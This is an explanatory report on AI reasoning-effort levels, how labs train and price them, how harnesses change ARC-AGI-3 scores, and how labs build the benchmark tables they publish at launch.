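Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this directly. They added a target length to each problem, such as an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens, and trained a small model with the following reward:

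reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer that takes exactly 1,000 tokens scores 1. One that takes 1,500 scores 0.85, because the 500 extra tokens subtract 0.15, and one that takes 4,000 scores only 0.1. A wrong answer of the right length scores 0, so exceeding the target by up to about 3,300 tokens still raises the model's score if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. With a larger constant, the model would follow the target more closely and give up more correct answers to do so. At the same lengths, L1 did better than the method of cutting the reasoning off, which suggests that a model can learn to plan for a short answer instead of having a long one interrupted.

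With Kimi k1.5 (2025), Moonshot instead aimed to stop the model from reasoning more than it needed to. The model generated several answers to each problem, and Moonshot compared their lengths. The shortest answer, if correct, received a bonus of 0.5, and the longest received a penalty of 0.5, with the others in between. Wrong answers could receive the penalty but never the bonus, so that the model could not increase its reward by giving up quickly. Moonshot introduced the penalty gradually because applying it from the start could slow learning. This method makes reasoning shorter in general but gives the developer no setting to adjust.

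OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) are the public models most similar to those in its API. The effort level that the developer chooses appears as a short line in the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation. OpenAI stated that it had trained the models to support three levels and that higher levels produce longer reasoning on average, but it did not publish the reward it used. One plausible method would be to put one of the three lines before each training problem and penalize length more heavily when the line specifies low effort. A model trained this way would learn what "low" means from the penalty on its tokens, without being given a number.

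OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how they train their closed models to respond to an effort level, or how many tokens each level typically uses. Their advice on caching is consistent with the level reaching the model as part of its input, as it does in gpt-oss. Reused text is discounted only when a new request begins exactly as an earlier one did. Anthropic warns that changing the effort for a whole request can lose that discount, since the level "shapes the rendered prompt". OpenAI advises developers to keep the original level unchanged and put any new one in a later item of the conversation. This advice doesn't show what the model learned to do with the level, or whether changing the level also affects anything outside the model.

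### What more effort buys

Artificial Analysis has tested several current models at every reasoning effort level. The latest version of its index combines nine tests, including business workflows, command-line work, physics problems and factual knowledge. The score is a composite, so a score of 57 does not mean that a model solved 57% of the tasks. The table below gives the results for GPT-6 Astra beside the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

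| Effort | GPT-6 Astra: score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Claude Fable 5.1: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 38 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 43 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 47 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 50 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 49 |

Most of Astra's improvement comes at the lower effort settings. Going from low to medium adds nine points for 7.9 million extra tokens, or about 0.9 million per point. Going from high to xhigh uses a quarter more tokens and leaves the rounded score unchanged, and going from xhigh to max adds two points for 22 million more, or 11 million per point. Medium, Astra's default, is a good starting point for developers with no special reason to choose another setting.

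The average cost per task rises from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. The cost increases 4.4-fold while output tokens increase 5.3-fold, because part of the cost is for input. For a product that talks to people, the wait may matter more than the price. Astra starts answering after about three seconds at low, six seconds at medium, 37 seconds at high and more than three minutes at max. Few customers would wait three minutes for a chatbot to start replying, but the delay would not matter to a programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight.

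Fable 5.1's score rises more steadily up to xhigh, and its cost per task goes from $4.47 at low to $10.85 at xhigh. Artificial Analysis (2026) had tested the same model at its launch on an earlier version of the index, where it scored from 58 at low to 66 at max. It used 143.7 million output tokens at max, eleven times the 13.1 million it used at low. Going from xhigh to max added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. Scores and costs are not comparable across versions of the index, but in both versions this last step raised the score very little.

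Harder and longer work can justify a higher effort setting. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in the index, gives models large projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files, and rates the results on a chess-style Elo scale. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports ratings of 1606 at high, 1693 at xhigh and 1720 at max. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* adds a rating of 1470 at medium and the missing prices, which are $10.41 per task at high and $14.26 at xhigh, compared with $17.79 at max. By the usual Elo formula, work done at high would beat work done at medium about 69% of the time. Xhigh would beat high about 62% of the time, for $3.85 more per task, and max would beat xhigh only about 54% of the time, for another $3.53. Results keep improving at higher effort levels than they do on the general index, but the step from xhigh to max is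 again the worst value.

A newer model at moderate effort can also match or beat an older one at higher effort. Opus 5 at high effort rated above the more expensive Claude Fable 5, which scored 1574 at $22.30 per task. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Developers who have raised the effort on an old model to get acceptable results therefore have reason to try a newer one before paying for max effort.

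Running a model at the top of the scale has become expensive. At max, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of the 74 models ranked in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, at an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. It generated 275 million output tokens, five times as many as Astra at max. It also processed 28.3 billion input tokens, about seventeen times as many as Astra's 1.68 billion. Most of the input was probably instructions and history that the agent sent again at each step. At Anthropic's list prices, the output alone would cost $11,000. The input would cost at least another $4,500, even if the full discount for repeated text applied to all of it. High effort therefore makes an agent take many more steps as well as reason longer at each one, so a developer who counts only the reasoning tokens will underestimate the bill.

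Anthropic recommends starting Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and reserving max for measuring the limit of the model's capability or for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), a review in the French trade press, considered the model worthwhile only at high effort and less efficient at medium and low. If LeMagIT is right about the lower levels, a developer who wants to save money would probably do better to choose a cheaper model than to reduce Fable 5.2's effort.

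### When longer reasoning stops helping or hurts

More reasoning can help only if the model has something left to work out. The model can use it to find an error in a calculation or test another explanation for a software fault, but can't easily use it to recover a fact it never learned. Scores on an index that mixes both kinds of task will therefore level off sooner than scores on a test of long calculations. The curves on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* typically flatten too, though it uses a different kind of test, unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

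Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. One task tells the model that someone has an apple and an orange, and that there is a 61% chance the apple is a Red Delicious, then asks how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but with more reasoning, the Claude models in the study became more likely to use the irrelevant probability in their answer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. They often began by reasonably assuming that hours of study mattered most, but after longer reasoning they gave more weight to factors that had little to do with grades. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this.

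These results are good evidence that extra reasoning can itself do harm, because the researchers varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke it and the models are now several generations old. Anthropic also warns that max effort can lead a more recent model, Opus 4.7, to overthink some tasks that require output in a fixed format or demand less intelligence. A lower effort level may give developers better results on such tasks, and a lower bill.

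*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. On easy versions, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder versions, but beyond a certain difficulty every model failed. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. The researchers interpreted this as a limit on how well reasoning scales. Critics pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the hardest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required the model to write out an impractically long list of moves. Stopping early on such puzzles doesn't show that a model cannot reason. Still, the falling token counts are a reminder that adaptive reasoning depends on the model's own estimate of what is worth trying, which can be wrong.

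Longer reasoning can seem to make answers worse when it doesn't. If a tester runs a model at one effort level and sorts its answers by length, the longest will often have a higher error rate, because hard questions cause both long reasoning and mistakes. This comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the model had stopped sooner. To find that out, the tester has to give the same model the same questions at several effort levels, with a token cap high enough for all of them.

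A small drop in score at a higher effort level may not reflect a real difference in performance. Fable 5.1 scores one point lower at max than at xhigh on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, but it scored one point higher at max on the September version. These results suggest that max costs more but performs about as well as xhigh on this kind of work.

### What an effort curve does not show

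These curves show how one model's performance changes as it uses more tokens. People sometimes use them to guess a model's size or how much computation its lab spends on it, but the curves don't measure the computation per token, which depends on the model's size and design and on the lab's hardware. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of Astra, and a steep curve could come from a small model that learned to reason at length as easily as from a very large one.

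Price doesn't reliably show how much computation a model uses either. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both models 53 points at max effort. Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. Their output prices per token were the same. Astra therefore cost less for the same score, but each of Fable's tokens could have required more or less computation than Astra's. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task. Sol could cost less because it is smaller, or because OpenAI trained it better, runs it more efficiently or accepted a lower profit, and the cost alone doesn't show which.

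The time a model takes is also a poor measure of how much it reasons. In two sets of figures from Artificial Analysis, Astra at max effort took 19.2 and 23.3 minutes per task, with the same number of output tokens. The times differed because the service ran at 45 tokens per second in one case and 37 in the other. If a developer notices that a model has become slower, the cause may be a busy data centre.

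The names of effort levels mislead more people than any of this, because they look like a common scale. On the September version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives an average cost per task at low effort of $0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.82 for Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives $1.10 for Opus 5 and $2.37 for Fable 5.1. "Low" therefore covered a ninefold range of cost. Token prices account for some of that range, but models also use different numbers of tokens at the same level. In the launch tests of Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol used slightly fewer output tokens at medium than Fable did at low. A table that compares two labs' models at high may therefore compare models that used very different amounts of reasoning.

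The same effort level can also mean different things across one lab's models. Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test every level again instead of keeping their old setting. Opus 4.7 follows the low and medium levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, so a task that Opus 4.6 completed at low by doing more than it was asked may need a higher level on Opus 4.7.

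Other companies' software can change the effort level before it reaches the model. For example, Vercel's gateway lets developers send requests to different labs' models in one format. For Gemini 3 models, its shared effort setting sends low as low and every other level as high. A developer who uses that setting to compare models at medium will be testing Gemini at high, with better answers and a larger bill than Google's own medium would give. Google's medium is available only through a separate option.

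The fairest comparisons ignore the names of the effort levels and fix something a buyer cares about, such as money or time. A tester can plot each model's score at every level against its cost or time per task, then see which model scores best for $2 or within ten minutes. A comparison at max shows how well each model does when cost hardly matters, which is useful to a forecaster who wants to know what is possible but much less useful to a firm with thousands of tasks a day. Max is not a true ceiling, since a pro mode, repeated attempts or better tools may improve the same model's results further.

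### Choosing a level by the cost of a solved task

A developer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the price per attempt isn't enough to choose an effort level. If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the developer retries until one succeeds, a solved task takes 1/*p* attempts and costs *c*/*p* on average.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 small software faults to repair with GPT-6 Astra, and automatic tests can tell whether a repair works. Each attempt costs the same as on the Artificial Analysis index, $1.42 at low and $6.24 at max, and 60% of attempts succeed at low and 80% at max. The success rates are invented because the index does not provide them. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.37 per repair at low and $7.80 at max. Max costs 4.4 times as much per attempt, so it would be cheaper per repair only if its success rate were more than 4.4 times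 as high. If max succeeds 80% of the time, the success rate at low would have to be below about 18%.

The formula overstates the benefit of retries because it assumes that every task has the same chance of success on each attempt. In practice, some tasks are easy and some are beyond the model at a given effort level. Suppose that at low effort, 500 of the faults are always repaired, 200 have an even chance on each attempt, and 300 are never repaired. The first round still repairs 60%. If the firm allows three attempts, it repairs 175 of the 200 uncertain faults on average, and wastes 900 attempts on the 300 that never succeed. The firm could instead try each fault once at low effort and send only the failures to max effort. Suppose also that max effort can repair everything that low effort repaired the first time, plus half of the rest.

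| Approach | Faults repaired | Total model cost | Cost per repair | Cost per repair if a person checks every attempt for $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, one attempt | 600 | $1,420 | $2.37 | $27.37 |
| Low, up to three attempts | 675 | $2,485 | $3.68 | $42.57 |
| Low, then max for the failures | 800 | $3,916 | $4.90 | $31.15 |
| Max, one attempt | 800 | $6,240 | $7.80 | $26.55 |

With automatic tests, low effort costs the least per repair, but it leaves 400 faults unrepaired. Rerunning those at max effort repairs 200 more, at $12.48 each. That is worthwhile if an unrepaired fault would cost the firm more than $12.48, as it would if a programmer had to spend an hour on it.

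The order changes in the last column, which assumes that the firm has no reliable tests and a person must spend $15 worth of time checking each attempt. The model's price is then a small part of the total, and failed attempts are expensive at any effort level. Max therefore becomes the cheapest option per repair, and repeated attempts at low become the most expensive. Firms that look only at their API bill can easily choose too low a level for work that people have to review.

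The faults left for the higher level are harder than average, so the model will probably reason about them for longer. If the 400 failures cost twice the average at max, the two-stage approach would cost $6,412, slightly more than running everything at max. The firm can check which approach is cheaper by running a sample of its own tasks at each level and recording the full cost of each attempt, including the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to use the highest levels only where their own tests show a clear benefit.

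## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

The harness, the software that runs a model during a test, can change a score more than the reasoning effort setting does. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. The games were the same, and the main difference between the harnesses was how much of its earlier reasoning the model could still use.

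### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that designs reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games. On each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and replies with a move, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The model isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what the keys do and how to win, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

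ARC Prize published 25 of the games for anyone to play. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models through their APIs, and another 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level scores:

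level score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

If the baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the model's moves heavily penalises trial and error. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The final result is the average over all the games.

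A score of 100% is well above a typical person's score, because the baseline excludes people who failed a level. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a model can reason, use tools or retry an invalid reply without adding to its move count. A harness that helps the model remember or plan between moves can therefore raise the score considerably.

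When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and found that the models often mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes completed a level without understanding how. ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models, but OpenAI later found that the harness was partly responsible.

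### The two settings OpenAI changed

ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple, with no tools and the same short prompt for every model. In its early trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without that harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses mostly reflect their designers' preparation, which doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

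GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the problem to the model's memory. The harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, without the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so about 40 grids would reach that limit even at one character per cell.

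OpenAI reran the public games with two general features of its API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels.

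Better memory can save many tokens. Suppose a game takes 100 moves, and working out its rules takes 3,000 tokens. A model that works out the rules again before every move uses 300,000 tokens. A model that works them out once, remembers them, and then spends 500 tokens on each move uses 53,000.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and did not publish separate results for the two settings. But the improvement is believable, because ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, also accepted much of the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that every API user can turn on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

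That headline's claim is weak because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, whereas Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games, run with the official harness. Nobody can safely convert one score into the other. The technical paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

A specialised harness raised Sol's score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% for Sol on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The score is somewhat inflated because they reran the lower-scoring games at higher effort and kept the better result. Even so, Sol has now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same 25 games.

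### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the lab's own features for managing long sessions, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize reports the score and total cost of each run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

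| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

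With the adapter, scores vary by only 3.2 points across effort levels, compared with 45.2 points with the standard harness. Astra scored far higher at low effort with the adapter than at max effort without it. The 99.9% score at high effort is not good evidence that high is better than max, because ARC Prize runs each test once and failing a single game completely would lower the score by 1.8 points.

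Surprisingly, Astra did worse at low effort than at none with the standard harness, and ARC Prize does not explain why. With its reasoning turned off, Astra may have worked through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness could carry forward. At low effort, some of that work would have moved into the hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one run at each level. Developers can't check, because OpenAI does not let them turn off Astra's reasoning. ARC Prize may have tested a pre-release version that still accepted the setting.

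Max effort cost the least with both harnesses, although more effort usually costs more. The likely reason is that every move needs another request to the model, and a model that understands a game finishes it with fewer wasted moves. With the standard harness, the low-effort run cost less than the medium and high runs, perhaps because Astra got stuck too early to reach the game's longer levels.

The adapter also saved time and money. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter across 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses. Over all recorded runs, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

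Astra, at max effort with the adapter, also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. People were still much cheaper. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, while Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game.

Under the standard harness, a model's notes are most of its memory. Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The 62.7% score therefore partly measures how well Astra decides what to write down, which is a useful skill for an agent but a different one from working out the rules of a game.

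### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had run Astra with its own harness, which changed two settings, but not that the other two scores came from the standard harness. OpenAI knew how much the harness could matter, because five weeks earlier it had argued that the standard one made Sol look much weaker than it was.

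With the standard harness, Astra still leads by 62.7% to 7.8%. That 54.9-point gap accounts for part of the 92.1-point difference in OpenAI's table, and the other 37.2 points are the difference between Astra's scores on the two harnesses.

The amount a harness adds depends on the model using it, so that split does not show how much of the difference the harness caused in general, and no fixed share of a score can be credited to the harness or the model. If Sol were to score 30% on the semi-private games with the adapter, the harness would add 22.2 points for Sol and 37.2 for Astra, and the models would be 69.9 points apart with the adapter.

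In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. The new headline, however, overstates the harness's role. Sol had scored 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, so they could not have produced a near-perfect score without a much better model. They are also documented features that any developer can use, as TNW acknowledges.

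Some early coverage reported the result correctly. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) put the standard score first, and Willison gave both scores and their costs on his blog. The information was easy to find because ARC Prize had published the full table at launch. But someone who read only OpenAI's table would have had to follow a footnote and then look up how the other models had been run.

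### The results for newer models

By November, several models had nearly perfect scores with an adapter. The standard scores for the newer models in this table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the foundation's end-of-year results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
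| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. It is presumably an adapter score, because it is so far above the standard one. Mowshowitz gave a slightly lower standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%, in November. Either standard score puts Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with the adapter.

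This reversal matters less than it seems to, because all four models score between 97% and 100% with the adapter. They can all play these games very well, but their scores are too close to show which is best. With the standard harness, the models' scores still differ clearly, perhaps because some are better at keeping notes.

ARC Prize's list of results can easily mislead readers in the same way as OpenAI's launch table. The list puts GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column as Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16%, with no mention of the harness. The foundation had promised in September to label each condition clearly on its leaderboard.

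### Which harness gives the better measure?

ARC Prize argues that all models should face the same conditions, which the standard harness provides. A lab can't raise its score by providing better software, so more of the difference between two scores comes from the models. The foundation also believes that a future general AI should need only this minimal interface. People solved the games without special preparation, so a model that needs an elaborate harness has not yet matched them.

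But the same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning during a long task, so discarding that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts a model that writes most of its plans in its visible replies. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered.

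Human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the human test than the standard harness is. A harness that lets the model write and run code no longer resembles the human test. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs to navigate a maze and predict the movements of its guards. ARC Prize treats that as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help.

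OpenAI argues that the adapter shows what customers get. ChatGPT and Codex already use retained reasoning and compaction, which developers can also use. A test without these features can make a model look incapable of work it does every day.

The drawback is that each lab has its own features, and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning those features preserve. A lab could also improve a feature for a particular benchmark and then offer it to everyone, which would meet Chollet's requirement of general availability without being entirely neutral. The boundary between model and harness is likely to keep moving. The technical paper predicted that labs would build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as OpenAI did with step-by-step reasoning in o1.

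The standard harness measures how models compare when they all have to manage their own notes through the same simple interface, while the adapter measures how well a model performs when a developer uses it as the lab intended. A firm that plans to run long tasks on OpenAI's API with both settings on should therefore give more weight to the adapter score. But if the firm's software switches between labs' models during a task, the software will lose hidden reasoning at each switch, so the standard score may be the better guide.

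Forecasters need a series of scores from one harness. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March to about 80% in November, which is very fast progress. That series is not perfectly consistent, though. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5%, also announced a change to the standard prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward.

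### Limits on turns, time and money

A harness also determines when an attempt ends. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human baseline number of moves on a level. A model that slow could score at most 4% on the level, so the technical paper calls the effect on scores negligible. But the levels come in order, so a model that would have learned the game after six times the baseline also loses the chance to play the later levels, which count for more.

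A turn limit had a larger effect on one of OpenAI's hacking tests. On the version of ExploitBench that uses recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI called Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

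Neither figure for Sol is fully satisfactory. OpenAI says that customers using max effort would not face the 300-turn limit, which favours the 11.5% figure. But according to TNW, that score comes from an effort level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol. After publication, OpenAI changed the figure in its launch table from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back. The table now shows 5.5%, with 11.5% in the footnote. Both scores support the conclusion that Astra is much better at this work, but a forecaster would estimate very different rates of progress from them.

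Time limits can also affect close comparisons. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, OpenAI removed the usual six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. It says this made little difference because both models are fast. But Sol scored 30.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 is listed at 30.4%, so even a small effect could have changed which was ahead. OpenAI does not say that it removed the limit for Anthropic's models.

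A spending limit can also end a test. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of its published Astra runs cost more than that, and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. If the foundation had enforced the cap, that run would have stopped after spending less than 40% of what it did. ARC Prize's leaderboard rules count unfinished tasks as wrong, so Astra's score would probably have been much lower.

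Whether a limit is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model learns, so a limit on moves fits its purpose. ExploitBench tests attacks, and a real attacker would not have to stop after 300 turns.

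## How do labs build the benchmark tables they publish at launch?

A lab builds its launch table from scores it measured itself and scores it took from rival labs, benchmark owners and independent testers. It chooses the tests, the models to compare, the settings, and which of several results to print. The table in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because it is long and its footnotes explain many of these choices. It compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

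### Forty rows in nine groups

The last two columns below compare Astra with the best score from another lab in each row.

| Group | Rows | Labelled internal | With another lab's score | Astra ahead | Astra behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Professional | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Coding | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Academic | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
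| Cybersecurity | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 27 | 21 | 5 |

Astra also ties with Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles on which every listed score is at least 97.5%.

In 13 rows, a third of the table, only OpenAI's models have scores. These rows can show that Astra improved on Sol, but not that it is better than competitors' models. One of them tests how accurately a model transcribes printed string quartets. Astra scores 0.84 and Sol 0.19, but Claude has no score, so a musician can't use the row to choose between Astra and Claude.

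Astra's record also depends on how many competing scores a row contains. Astra leads all ten rows that have one or two scores from other labs. In the 17 rows that have three or four, it leads 11, ties one and loses five. Any model is more likely to be beaten when a row has more competing scores, so a lead over one rival deserves much less weight than a lead over four. For the same reason, the pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI left out scores that would have beaten Astra's.

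### Which tests, and which version of each

A lab can run many more benchmarks than it publishes. Suppose two equally good models each beat the other on 30 of 60 benchmarks. If one lab publishes all 30 of its wins and only ten of its losses, its model wins 75% of the 40 comparisons in the table, even though every score is accurate. Outsiders can't count the results a lab left out, so they can only run the missing benchmarks themselves and see whether the model does worse on them.

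OpenAI did include some results where Astra clearly loses. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Astra is behind all three Claude models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores 57.2%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. OpenAI could have dropped both rows without most readers noticing. However, the exam row has no score for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved on it.

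The presentation was less balanced than the table. On launch day, OpenAI put charts for five benchmarks near the top of the page. Astra led on all five, and on four of them it beat the best rival by about ten points or more. The benchmarks Astra lost were in the table but not in these charts.

A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify the test. One row in OpenAI's table is labeled "OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score)". OSWorld tests how well a model operates a desktop computer. The label gives the version by date and indicates that OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access and gave partial credit for unfinished ones. A model that gets 70% of the way through every task but finishes none would score 70% with partial credit and zero without it.

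A new version of a benchmark can change how models compare with each other, as well as their scores. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, on which Astra was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and 0.3 ahead of Sol. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol, apparently on a revised index. Astra's improvement on Sol therefore looked negligible in OpenAI's table but substantial in the later results.

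### Which rivals, and which cells stay empty

The four columns for other labs' models have room for 160 scores. OpenAI filled 71 of those cells and left 89 empty.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only two days before OpenAI announced Astra. OpenAI still included 17 scores for Fable 5.1, and a lack of time may explain some of the gaps. But the model has no score in any of the three computer-use rows, although OpenAI called Astra "the world's best computer use model". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the launch materials VentureBeat received in advance contained the same phrase. The table supports the claim against Claude Opus 5, which scores 70.2% on OSWorld compared with Astra's 72.6%, but it provides no evidence about computer use by the newest Claude model.

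Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in only eight rows, five of them in the coding group. It comes last in six and second in the other two, behind Astra by 0.3 points on the coding test DeepSWE and by 0.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Its results are uneven, so in the rows where it has no score, it could have done poorly or come very close to the top score. OpenAI does not explain why it chose this model to represent Google, which uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models.

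OpenAI's table leaves out Meta's models, which changes who comes first in at least one row. Astra leads the DeepSWE row with 74.1%, but Vellum, a company that sells software for building AI products, noted that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week with a score of 75.4%. OpenAI may not have had time to add it. Meta's score is also first-party, measured at its model's maximum reasoning setting, and the 1.3-point difference amounts to one or two of the test's 113 tasks.

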